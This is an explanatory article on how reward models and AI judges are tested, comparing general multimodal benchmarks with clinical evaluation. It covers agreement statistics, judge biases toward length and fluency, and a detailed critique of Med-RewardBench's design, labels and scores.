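# Testing Reward Models and Judges for Medical AI: Why Clinical Answers Need Different Tests from General Benchmarks

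## What are reward models and judges, and how are they normally tested?

Reward models and judges are AI systems that score the answers of other AI systems. Developers use them because language models produce far more text than people can read and grade. In medicine, that text may be a reading of a chest X-ray, advice to a patient or a summary of a hospital stay. A company can use the scores to decide which model to train further, release or trust with a clinical task. If the scorer cannot tell a sound clinical answer from a dangerous one, those decisions are unreliable. Researchers therefore test the scorers too, which they call meta-evaluation.

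The solver is the model that produces the answer. A judge is a language model, or a multimodal model (one that takes images as well as text), prompted or trained to grade that answer. A reward model gives the answer a score, which developers use to train another model or to choose among its answers. Judges and reward models overlap because a judge's grades can serve as rewards. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) describes two common designs. One adds a small component to a language model so that it outputs a number, and the other asks a model in words which answer is better. Asking in words works with any chat model, but *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that writing out a verdict is slow, and that long inputs make it slower.

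### What the scores are for

The oldest use is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a limited number of answers, a reward model learns from their comparisons, and its scores then steer the solver through a much larger number of answers that no person reads. The comparisons come as preference pairs: two answers to the same question, with a label for the better one. To turn pairs into scores, most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

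P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose a reward model gives one reading of an X-ray a score of 2.0 and another reading 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula predicts that an expert would prefer the first reading with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%. Training adjusts the scores to make the experts' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the expert's choice. The penalty is 0.20 if the expert picked the first reading and 1.70 if the expert picked the second, so a confident mistake changes the model much more than a correct prediction does.

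Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to both leaves the prediction at 82%. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that this kind of training therefore determines the scores only up to an added constant, which may differ from one prompt to the next. If an answer about a rash scores 3.0 and an answer about a fracture scores 2.0, we can't tell from the scores which answer is better. A hospital that wanted to release every answer above some cutoff would need more than the Bradley-Terry score to justify the cutoff.

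The second use, best-of-n, leaves the solver unchanged. The solver writes n answers to a question and the judge picks one. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested this with eight answers per question on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions with images. A small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, got 35.7% right on its own and 52.5% when GPT-4o chose among its answers. The score rose because the eight answers often included a correct one that GPT-4o could pick.

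Judges also grade free-text answers, which no program can match against a key. In *LabOPBench* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory decisions, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score the open-ended answers separately, and the benchmark averages their scores. Both judges are also among the eight models tested, and they placed second and third. The choice of judge can change scores considerably. In *CLBench-V* (2026), a benchmark of learning from images and documents, three sizes of one model family graded the same two sets of answers. The smallest judge gave an average score of 0.21 and the largest 0.16. Each average therefore reflects both the answers and the judge, and a reader who sees only one average cannot separate the two effects.

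### Solving and judging are different tasks

Testing a solver measures whether it answers a question correctly, while testing a judge measures whether it recognises the better of two answers that somebody else wrote. Yasunaga and colleagues call these the base task and the judgment task. One of their examples shows a traffic light with a sign and asks in how many directions a waiting car could go. The solver must answer "three". The judge must choose between an answer that gives three directions and explains them and another that gives two, so it has a 50% chance of being right by guessing. It may also be right for a poor reason, such as favouring the longer answer.

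A model can have either of these abilities without the other. For the exam questions in Multimodal RewardBench, human experts read the solvers' reasoning where the final answer was correct, and their objections to that reasoning removed 40% of the samples. A test that checks only the solver's final answer would have counted all of those as successes. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on such cases, using pairs in which both answers reach the correct result but one does so by faulty reasoning. Knowing the correct result doesn't help a judge choose between them. On the text-only pairs of this kind, GPT-4o chose the sound answer 55.8% of the time and GPT-5 75.9%, where guessing would score 50%. The scorer that Li, Fan and colleagues built can judge answers but produces no text. It consists of a few thousand trained numbers attached to the inside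 of a frozen model, and at its largest size it scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, above GPT-4o's published 65.8%.

### How a general benchmark is made

Researchers usually test judges on a large set of preference pairs that people have checked. The main score is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer as the people did. Random guessing scores 50%. Most of the work in building a test is deciding which pairs to keep, and three well-known benchmarks use different methods to choose them.

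Li, Wei and colleagues wanted VL-RewardBench to contain answer pairs that models find hard to judge. They ran four small multimodal models three times on each pair in a large existing pool, with the answers in random order, and kept the 3,785 pairs that all four got wrong. Graduate students then removed pairs with wrong labels, poor images or only stylistic differences, along with questions needing "domain expertise beyond graduate-level knowledge", which left 932. For reasoning questions, commercial models wrote the answers, the team paired only answers whose lengths differed by less than 10%, GPT-4o drafted the labels and people checked them. This added 318 pairs, for a total of 1,250. The expertise rule is sensible when the annotators are computer science students, but it also removes questions that only a radiologist could settle.

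Selecting pairs this way has a large effect on the scores. GPT-4o reached 62.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 62.5%. These scores are averaged over the three task categories because 60% of the pairs are hallucination questions, which ask about things that may not be in the image. Qwen2-VL-72B, a larger version of one of the four models used as filters, got 43.0%, which is worse than guessing. On randomly chosen pairs with the same mix of tasks, the Gemini models scored above 95%. A score of 62% therefore measures a judge's accuracy on pairs chosen for difficulty, not on ordinary answers.

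Multimodal RewardBench, by Yasunaga and colleagues, has 5,211 answer pairs in six broad areas: correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering. Medicine is one of several fields in the knowledge area. For the exam and mathematics questions, they sampled ten answers from one model and paired a correct one with an incorrect one, so that style would not reveal which was correct. Experts, paid $250 an hour, checked the reasoning. At the benchmark's release in February 2025, the best judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 72%.

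Multimodal RewardBench 2 has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks. In three of them, the judge assesses images that a model generated or edited. Only the fourth, reasoning about images, resembles a question about a scan. For the three image-making tasks, Hu and colleagues ran nine judges over the candidate pairs in both orders, dropped any pair on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed, and gave each remaining pair to three annotators. They then discarded pairs on which the annotators disagreed strongly or were undecided, about half of the total. The annotators agreed 95.6% of the time on the pairs that were left, in large part because of this discarding. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 76.3% across the four tasks, GPT-5 72.2% and GPT-4o 59.7%.

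### Where the scores stand now

The launch scores of the two older benchmarks are no longer current. The table lists them alongside the results that Yang and colleagues published in April 2026.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench (category average, %) | Multimodal RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, at launch | 62.4 | 71.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, at launch | 62.5 | 72.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
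| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5 | 75.0 | 64.6 |
| Reward model by Yang and colleagues (4 billion parameters) | 82.2 | 73.2 |

A trained judge in *Rationale Matters* (2026) scored even higher on Multimodal RewardBench, at 85.6%. Researchers still use Multimodal RewardBench 2 to test newer reward models. In *Think Before You Score* (2026), a reward model with 9 billion parameters scores higher than GPT-4.1 on the benchmark's text-to-image part.

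The two benchmarks rank the models differently. GPT-5 leads the general-purpose models on one and trails even GPT-4o's old score on the other. Scores for the same model also differ between papers. Qwen3-VL-8B gets 64.7% on VL-RewardBench according to Yang and colleagues and 51.7% in *MSRL* (2026), a gap as large as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Differences in prompting may explain this gap. Leakage is also a risk, because many of VL-RewardBench's pairs come from public collections such as RLAIF-V, which developers also use to train reward models.

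Some of the scores measure the wrong thing. The bias questions in Multimodal RewardBench ask, for example, whether a person in a photograph is rich or poor, and the correct answer is "unclear". Li, Fan and colleagues trained scorers of several sizes with the same method. The smallest got 99.8% on these questions, and one four times as large got 18.7%. They traced the difference to a reversal in the link between answer length and score. Multimodal RewardBench 2 exposed another shortcut. GPT-5 was right on 88.2% of mixed pairs when the better answer contained an image, but on only 38.9% when the better answer was plain text. Labels can also be wrong. *RubricRM* (2026) found mismatched images and incorrect preferences in GenAI-Bench, another pairwise benchmark, so three experts relabeled the pairs.

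Does a higher score at least mean a more useful judge? Li, Wei and colleagues found that it did: across six judges, accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlated above 0.9 with the gain from best-of-n. Hu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 with seven judges. Li, Fan and colleagues disagree, on the evidence of their own small scorers. Two of these had nearly the same accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench (59.7% and 60.3%) and differed by 6.4 points at spotting hallucinations. Another, which they retrained on a solver's own mistakes, fell on VL-RewardBench and yet became the better selector of captions, cutting a measure of invented objects by 5.1 points. Both results can be true. The earlier correlations span judges from weak to very strong, and a gap that wide probably carries over to practice. A gap of a few points may not. The 4-billion-parameter reward model in the table beats GPT-5 by 7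 points on VL-RewardBench, but when Yang and colleagues asked for the best of four answers, it found the annotators' favourite 62.5% of the time and GPT-5 87.1%. (GPT-5 wrote some of those answers, which may have helped it.)

Med-RewardBench later carried the pairwise design into medicine.

### Measuring agreement

Pairwise accuracy is a form of percent agreement, the share of cases on which the judge and the expert give the same verdict. It is simple to interpret but can easily be inflated. Suppose a physician and a judge each mark 100 answers as acceptable or unsafe.

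| | Physician: acceptable | Physician: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: acceptable | 87 | 7 | 94 |
| Judge: unsafe | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 answers, but the judge rated seven of the ten unsafe answers acceptable. A judge that rated every answer acceptable would also have reached 90% agreement.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

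where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Here p_e is 0.90 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.852, so κ is (0.90 − 0.852) / 0.148, or 0.32. The judge that accepts everything gets exactly 0, and perfect agreement gets 1. For preference pairs in random order chance agreement is 50%, so the 72% of early 2025 amounts to a kappa of 0.44. The people who checked VL-RewardBench averaged 0.70 with one another on a sample of 100 pairs.

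Kappa treats false alarms and missed unsafe answers alike. If the 7 and the 3 in the table are swapped, so that the judge raises seven false alarms and misses three unsafe answers, kappa stays at 0.32, though a clinic would much prefer the second judge. Kappa also depends on how common each label is. With 50 acceptable and 50 unsafe answers and five errors of each kind, agreement is again 90%, but kappa is 0.80. This makes it hard to compare kappas from test sets with different shares of unsafe answers.

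Many medical evaluations use a scale, such as 1 to 5, and plain kappa penalizes a 4 against a 5 as much as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty w that grows with its size, often the square of the distance, and compares the total penalty with the total expected by chance: κ_w = 1 − Σ(w × observed share) / Σ(w × expected share). With squared distances, a four-point gap is penalized sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. This suits most scales, but it can hide small disagreements that matter. If 3 means "safe to send" and 2 means "do not send", a judge that keeps giving 3 where physicians give 2 receives only the smallest penalty for each disagreement.

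Rank correlation measures only whether two raters put the answers in the same order. The usual measures, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau, run from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order). If a physician gives three answers 1, 2 and 3 and the judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, the rank correlation is 1, even though the two disagreed on every score and the judge passed an answer the physician put at the bottom of the scale. A judge can also rank ten solvers correctly while misgrading many single answers, because its errors average out over each solver's hundreds of answers. That may be enough for a developer choosing between solvers, but it doesn't show that the judge can reliably grade the single answer a patient receives.

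## What must a clinical judge notice that general benchmarks do not test?

Some clinical mistakes don't show in the wording of an answer. In an invented case, a 24-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with sudden pain on the right side of his chest and some breathlessness. His X-ray shows a pneumothorax, which means air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and part of the lung has collapsed. A junior doctor gives the X-ray to two models and asks what it shows and what to do next.

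Answer A is three tidy paragraphs long. It covers the image quality, the normal heart size and the absence of pneumonia, fluid and broken ribs. It concludes that the man has strained a muscle, recommends ibuprofen and rest, and lists symptoms that should prompt him to return. Answer B reads, in full: "Right pneumothorax, moderate. Do not send home. Senior review now."

A grader might give these marks out of 5:

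| Criterion (invented example) | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 | 3 |
| Detail | 5 | 2 |
| Clarity | 5 | 4 |
| **General total** | **14** | **9** |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 1 | 5 |
| Clinical relevance | 2 | 5 |
| Safety | 1 | 4 |
| **Clinical total** | **4** | **14** |

A scores higher on the general criteria but much lower on the clinical ones. B loses a mark on safety because it doesn't say what to do if the man gets worse while he waits. A isn't helpful at all, since it might send the man home with a collapsed lung, and a good grader would never have given it a 4. But the grader has to find the pneumothorax first, and the criteria "helpful", "detailed" and "clear" don't require anyone to go back to the image.

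Adding the criteria together doesn't reliably fix this. B wins by 23 to 18 across all six. But if the designer also includes tone and organisation, and A scores 5 and B scores 2 on each, A wins by 28 to 27, even though the patient still has a collapsed lung. A clinical test therefore needs some criteria that high scores for presentation can't outweigh.

### Accuracy, relevance and safety

An answer is diagnostically accurate if its findings and diagnosis match what the patient has, as far as the image, history and tests can show. It is clinically relevant if it addresses the decision the clinician or patient faces. It is safe if acting on it creates no avoidable risk of harm, whether from what it says or what it leaves out.

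Researchers word these criteria differently. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines correctness as agreement with current medical knowledge and relevance as addressing the specific medical question. It scores the communication of risks separately, because a correct answer can still harm a reader by omitting a danger. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and sorted their rubrics into eight types, including separate types for factuality, completeness, relevance and safety.

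An answer can meet one criterion and fail another. Suppose a nurse orders an X-ray to check whether a feeding tube has reached the stomach, and the model correctly describes an old rib fracture and a slight curve of the spine. The description is accurate but doesn't tell the nurse whether to start the feed. Another model correctly diagnoses pneumonia and recommends amoxicillin, a standard treatment, for a patient with a severe penicillin allergy. That answer is accurate and relevant but could kill the patient. A third model mistakes a fold of skin for a pneumothorax but recommends that a radiologist confirm the finding before anyone acts. That error would probably take up only a few minutes of the radiologist's time.

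How people should grade a clinical answer also depends on which quality they are grading. Bologna and colleagues had six physicians grade 300 answers to real patients' questions, some as whole answers and some sentence by sentence. The physicians' chance-corrected agreement on correctness rose from 0.74 for whole answers to about 0.9 for single sentences, but their agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3. A reader can check a fact in isolation but needs the whole answer to see whether it answers the question. Agreement on how well the answers communicated risks was low with both methods.

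A judge can therefore be good at one criterion and poor at another. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. *AI Consilium* recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. This seems right, because good results on clarity could hide a failure on safety in a single agreement figure.

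### What makes a clinical answer hard to grade

Most obviously, a clinical judge needs medical knowledge. A high score on VL-RewardBench reveals little about that knowledge because the benchmark leaves out specialist questions. Even a judge that has the knowledge may not use it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, presenting each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials, and the wrong answers misled it even on basic problems it could solve by itself. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and put its solution in the prompt, the failures fell to 3. This remedy depends on the judge solving the problem correctly by itself, which it may not do with a difficult X-ray.

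Judges newer than GPT-4 can also be brittle. In one study that Li, Li and colleagues cover, Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts and reached a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators, but 0.24 on deliberately altered concepts.

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because the reader sees nothing to question. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an answer that correctly explains a drug's benefits but leaves out a dangerous interaction, giving the patient no reason to look further. To test whether judges notice such gaps, they had Llama 3.3-70B, OpenBioLLM-70B (which has extra medical training) and GPT-5 Mini grade two sets of answers to patients' questions for completeness. Clinicians' assessments or criteria were the standard.

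The measure was AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Random scoring would give 0.5, and the judges got between 0.49 and 0.66. The medical training gave no advantage. If a clinic had used these scores to decide which answers a clinician should read, the clinician would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

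Judges also sometimes agreed with clinicians for different reasons. When both rated an answer incomplete, their explanations raised the same main concern in only 24.6% of cases. For a question about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about dropping weights on the abdomen, while the judge's explanation cited missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Revising the answer to satisfy the judge would not have addressed the clinician's concern. GPT-5 Mini categorized the explanations, so the percentages are approximate. DeLucia and colleagues also did not test the largest models.

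An earlier study by Diekmann and colleagues found 89% agreement between the same model, OpenBioLLM-70B, and human annotators on missing content. That figure is raw agreement, which would be misleadingly high if most answers were complete. This may be why the model looked good in one study and no better than chance in the other.

Errors also differ greatly in how much harm they could do. In one of DeLucia and colleagues' data sets, clinicians had graded omissions as mild, moderate, severe or life-threatening, and the worst omission set the score for the whole answer, from 0.75 for a mild one to 0 for a life-threatening one. Pairwise accuracy counts choosing an answer with a clumsy sentence and choosing one that misses a pneumothorax as equal errors. When DeLucia and colleagues added examples from clinicians to the prompts, the judges overlooked fewer omissions but more often dismissed the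 ones they found as unimportant. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 49 studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* and found none that tested severity calibration, meaning whether a judge's scores reflect how much harm an error could do.

The right answer may also change with the patient. A healthy young adult with a small pneumothorax and few symptoms may need only observation, whereas a patient on a ventilator with the same X-ray will often need a drain, because the machine can force more air into the chest. A judge that sees only the image and the answer cannot tell whether "observe and repeat the X-ray" is good advice. The setting matters too, since "get a CT scan today" is little use in a clinic without a scanner. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found no study that tested whether judges consider a patient's other illnesses, medicines and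 earlier treatment.

Finally, fluent writing can hide a wrong reading of the image. The evidence for this comes mostly from text. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers containing lists by adding rephrased versions of the list items, which gave no new information. The padding misled Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 91.3% of the time and GPT-4 8.7% of the time. Li, Li and colleagues report similar errors in medical studies, where judges rewarded fluency despite factual errors and mistook an assertive tone for professional credibility. Images add a further problem, because a judge that can't read the scan can assess only the prose.

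### Does agreement fall in expert fields?

Much of the early confidence in AI judges came from Zheng and colleagues' 2023 finding that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time. They wrote 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics, coding and the humanities, and collected answers from six models. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. The 85% figure excludes ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. With those included, agreement was 66%, compared with 33% for random guessing. None of the eight question categories was medical, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their study "largely neglects safety".

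Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared GPT-4's judgments with those of professionals. They wrote 25 questions on dietetics and 25 on mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to questions in their own field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers. The team then recruited ten lay people per field to judge the pairs too.

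| Field | Judge with experts or labellers | Experts or labellers with one another | Judge with lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat, 2023, without ties | 85% | 81% | not tested |
| Dietetics | 64% | 75% | 80% |
| Mental health | 60% | 72% | 80% |

With two options in random order, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.70, 64% to 0.28, and 60% to 0.20. The experts also agreed with one another less than the graduate students did, but only by 6 to 9 points, while the judge's agreement fell by 21 to 25 points. So disagreement among experts probably explains only part of the drop.

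The drop cannot all be attributed to medicine, though, because Zheng and colleagues compared models of very different quality, which made many of the choices easy. GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. The comparison between lay people and professionals is more convincing because the questions, the answers and the judge stayed the same. GPT-4 agreed with the lay people more often than with the professionals. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that developers mostly train models on lay people's preferences, which fits the result, but they did not test this.

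The written explanations suggest that the professionals and GPT-4 judged answers by different criteria. A psychologist called one answer harmful because it gave a reader a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. A dietitian objected that an answer about the ketogenic diet and diabetes did not stress the dangers. GPT-4 often missed such problems, and its explanations tended to repeat the question or the answer. It also equated clarity with detail, whereas the professionals preferred short answers that a worried client could follow.

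Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement on which answer was better overall by 4 points in each field, or one question out of 25. On clarity in mental health, the same instruction cut agreement from 70% to 40%. Those two percentages are each based on only about ten questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the instruction clearly does not replace expertise.

Larger reviews are more mixed. Across 13 healthcare studies, Li, Li and colleagues found that judges' agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%, close to the old figure for general chat. Bologna and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with physicians on correctness and relevance about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. The type of task seems to matter more than whether it is medical. Li, Akhtar and colleagues report agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation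 and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning, although the studies used different measures and physicians also agree less with one another on the complex tasks. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) finds that newer models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5) still differ from physicians and from each other, by amounts that depend on the task.

### Does a good general ranking carry over?

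No published study appears to have directly tested whether the judge that ranks first on a general benchmark will also rank first on a clinical one. The nearest evidence is from *RewardBench 2* (2025), which compares the scores of 17 reward models on five general tests and finds correlations between 0.89 and 0.98, but none of the five tests is clinical. *Med-RewardBench* (2025), a medical test with images, compares its design with that of VL-RewardBench and lists expert annotation and scoring on several dimensions as the differences. This comparison does not cover how the same judges rank on both tests.

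The missing experiment, which would be fairly simple, is to run the same judges on a general and a clinical benchmark and compute the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. The judges should be close in strength, because developers usually have to choose among similar judges. Safety should be scored separately from the rest.

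## How does Med-RewardBench test a medical judge, and what did it find?

*Med-RewardBench* gives a judge a medical image, a question about it and two answers, and the judge picks the better answer. Three physicians compared the same pairs of answers, and the judge's score is the percentage of its choices that match theirs. Researchers at Shenzhen University and several partner institutions released the test in August 2025 and presented it that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They tested 32 models as judges. The best, OpenAI's o1, matched the physicians on 68.86% of the overall choices.

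### From five datasets to 1,026 cases

Med-RewardBench's images and questions come from five public datasets: PubMedVision, LLaVA-Med, Quilt-Instruct, CARES and RULE. The images cover radiology, histology (tissue under a microscope) and general medicine. The questions ask for a diagnosis, the location of a finding or a description. Each case has one image and one question, with no follow-up.

Med-RewardBench removed easy questions by having five small models, with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters, try to answer them. It kept a question if fewer than three of the five got it right. This filter selects questions that are hard to answer, whereas VL-RewardBench's selected pairs that were hard to judge. A hard question may still be easy to judge if one of the two answers is plainly bad. But the filter doesn't put any particular judge at a disadvantage, as VL-RewardBench's probably did with Qwen2-VL-72B.

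Next, the team drew 80 questions at random for each of 13 organs or body regions, and a panel of medical professionals checked them for clinical relevance, accuracy, complexity and image quality. The panel could rewrite or remove poor questions. The finished test has 1,026 of the original 1,040 cases, so the panel removed only 14, half of them about the eye. That is a light screening compared with Multimodal RewardBench, where experts' objections removed 40% of the exam samples.

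Twelve models with 7 to 72 billion parameters then answered every question, and the team drew two of the twelve answers at random. The judge therefore faces ordinary mistakes that nobody designed. But some pairs contain two right answers or two wrong ones, and ties aren't allowed. If both answers miss a collapsed lung, the physicians still have to prefer one, and the label shows only which wrong answer they thought was less bad. The filter favoured hard questions, so pairs of wrong answers could be common, but the team doesn't report how many there are.

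The physicians preferred the first answer in 51.3% of cases and the second in 48.7%. A judge that always picked the first would therefore score 51.3%, a slightly better baseline than 50%.

### Six dimensions, including creativity but not safety

For each pair, the physicians chose the better answer on accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity and responsiveness, and then overall. They made the overall choice separately instead of adding up the other five, so a physician could reject an answer for one fatal error, such as a missed diagnosis, even if it was better presented.

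Med-RewardBench reports that the judges received the same instruction as the physicians, but the paper prints a different document for each.

| Dimension | Guideline for the physicians | Prompt for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Medically correct and based on evidence | Correct and precise |
| Relevance | Keeps to the question and the image | Addresses the question or topic |
| Comprehensiveness | Covers what matters clinically, such as other diagnoses and risks | Covers all relevant aspects of the topic |
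| Creativity | Reasons with insight, for example by noticing subtle signs and proposing an early diagnosis | Is original and innovative |
| Responsiveness | Answers the inquiry with clear clinical structure | Engages with the question, with regard to context and clarity |
| Overall | Better on all criteria together | Better on all criteria together |

The difference matters most for creativity. A physician who follows the guideline would reward an answer for spotting a faint shadow at the edge of a lung. A judge that follows the prompt might reward an unusual explanation. Averaging the scores in the paper's 13 organ tables shows how far this dimension can come apart from the others:

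| Judge | Accuracy | Relevance | Comprehensiveness | Creativity | Responsiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 57% | 64% | 58% | 56% | 56% |
| GLM-4v | 63% | 57% | 70% | 41% | 53% | 62% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 63% | 58% | 74% | 69% | 60% | 65% |

GLM-4v, an open model with 9 billion parameters, agrees with the physicians on creativity less than half the time. This suggests that it applied a different meaning of the word, since random guessing would produce agreement near 50%. All three judges do best on comprehensiveness. One likely reason is that longer answers usually cover more, and a judge can identify the longer answer without understanding the image. Both the guideline and the prompt include a warning against being swayed by length, but that may not be enough to prevent it.

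The creativity dimension would be better named "insight" and defined as the guideline defines it, with the same definition given to the judges. There is some case for testing it, because a second reader is useful when they notice what the first one missed. But an early diagnosis from subtle signs is valuable only if it is correct, which accuracy already covers, and an original diagnosis that is wrong leads to needless tests. The paper's introduction also contrasts medicine with general settings, which it says can tolerate some creativity.

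Med-RewardBench does not include safety as a separate dimension. Comprehensiveness includes risks and accuracy includes agreement with clinical guidelines, so a dangerous answer could lose on either, but readers can't tell from a judge's score how often the judge preferred the more dangerous answer. Yasunaga and colleagues made safety one of the six areas of their general benchmark. The omission is common in medical benchmarks. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed dozens of them in *Beyond the Leaderboard* and found that designers had neglected safety-critical dimensions. Four of the people who wrote that review had also worked on Med-RewardBench.

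Adding safety as a seventh dimension wouldn't be enough, because many of the questions ask what an image shows, and few answers to such questions recommend an action. Scoring safety would require questions about what to do next, like the junior doctor's question about the man with chest pain.

### What three general practitioners can settle

The three physicians who labelled the pairs are registered general practitioners with four to five years of clinical experience. They trained on the guideline before they started, and a majority vote settled the uncertain cases.

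To check the labels, the team drew 84 of the uncertain cases and reported that at least two of the three physicians agreed on every item. That is guaranteed when three people choose between two options. How often all three agree is more informative, though even three people tossing coins would do so 25% of the time. The team says that all three agreed completely on most dimensions, which is encouraging given that these were the uncertain cases, but reports no chance-corrected measure such as kappa. It also doesn't report how one physician scores against the other two, so it's hard to say whether o1's 69% is far below what a physician would get or fairly close to it.

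A general practitioner can tell whether an answer addresses the question and gives sensible advice, and should catch a gross error about a chest X-ray. But some of the images need a specialist. Quilt-Instruct consists of questions about tissue slides, which pathologists read, and the paper's worked example is a fluorescein angiogram, a picture of the back of the eye that an ophthalmologist takes after injecting a dye. If one answer reports leaking vessels and the other reports none, three generalists could all prefer the one that sounds more plausible, and their unanimous label could still be wrong.

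The worked example also shows how a judge can go astray. The question asks what the angiogram mainly shows about the condition of the retina. Answer A reports abnormal blood vessels. Answer B reports the retina's blood vessels and adds that they supply oxygen and nutrients, which is true of every retina and doesn't describe a condition. GPT-4o preferred B on all six dimensions. It called A too narrow and praised B for covering possible abnormalities and blockages, neither of which B mentions. (The printed answers may be shortened versions, which would explain part of this.)

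A specialist check would not be expensive, because one ophthalmologist could relabel all 73 eye cases. The share of labels that changed would indicate how far to trust the other labels. A pathologist would need to check the tissue slides in the same way. The slides have no category of their own because the team sorted the cases into eight clinical departments that don't include pathology.

### The scores

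The table gives the printed overall scores of some of the judges.

| Judge | Type | Agreement with the physicians (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | Proprietary | 68.86 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | Open | 65.27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Open | 64.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Proprietary | 63.51 |
| InternVL3-8B | Open | 62.30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Proprietary | 60.26 |
| MedDr (40 billion parameters) | Medical | 57.84 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision (7 billion) | Medical | 55.58 |
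| Qwen2-VL-7B | Open | 52.16 |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 52.06 |
| Med-Flamingo (9 billion) | Medical | 51.33 |

With chance at 50%, o1's score corresponds to a kappa of about 0.38. Med-RewardBench reports a strong link between a model's size and its ability to judge, but the table only partly supports this. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores within 0.3 points of a model ten times its size and nearly 13 points above the older Qwen2-VL-7B, which is the same size, so being a generation newer seems to have helped more than being larger.

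These Med-RewardBench scores are probably out of date. All the proprietary judges date from 2024, and on VL-RewardBench, GPT-5 later scored about 12 points above Gemini 1.5 Pro. The conference version of the paper covers the same 32 models, and no one appears to have published scores for newer ones. Newer models would be easy enough to test, because a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, points to a copy of the benchmark's data and provides one script that collects a model's verdicts and another that computes its accuracy. The page is titled *Med-RewardBench Inference and Evaluation*.

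### How much of the ranking is noise?

A score on a limited number of cases would come out somewhat differently on another sample of similar cases. The usual 95% interval for a score p on n cases is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For o1, with p = 0.6886 and n = 1,026, this gives ±2.8 percentage points, so its agreement with these physicians on similar cases would plausibly lie between 66% and 72%. Its 3.6-point lead over Qwen2-VL-72B is smaller than the 4.1-point margin for the difference between two such scores, treated as independent. Both judges saw the same pairs, so a case-by-case comparison could narrow that margin, but it would need the individual verdicts.

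The intervals for a single organ are much wider, at ±11 points for 80 cases and a score near 50%. The highest of o1's organ scores is 73% for the brain, and the lowest is 64% for the lower limb. Even with 80 cases each, the margin for that difference is about 14 points, so the 9-point gap doesn't show that o1 judges brain images better. The paper offers explanations for such gaps, for instance that models judge heart images well because of strong reasoning in that field, but the gaps may not reflect real differences. If all 32 judges were guessing on all 13 organs, about 20 of the 416 scores would still fall outside their 95% intervals, and some would look like skill with a particular organ.

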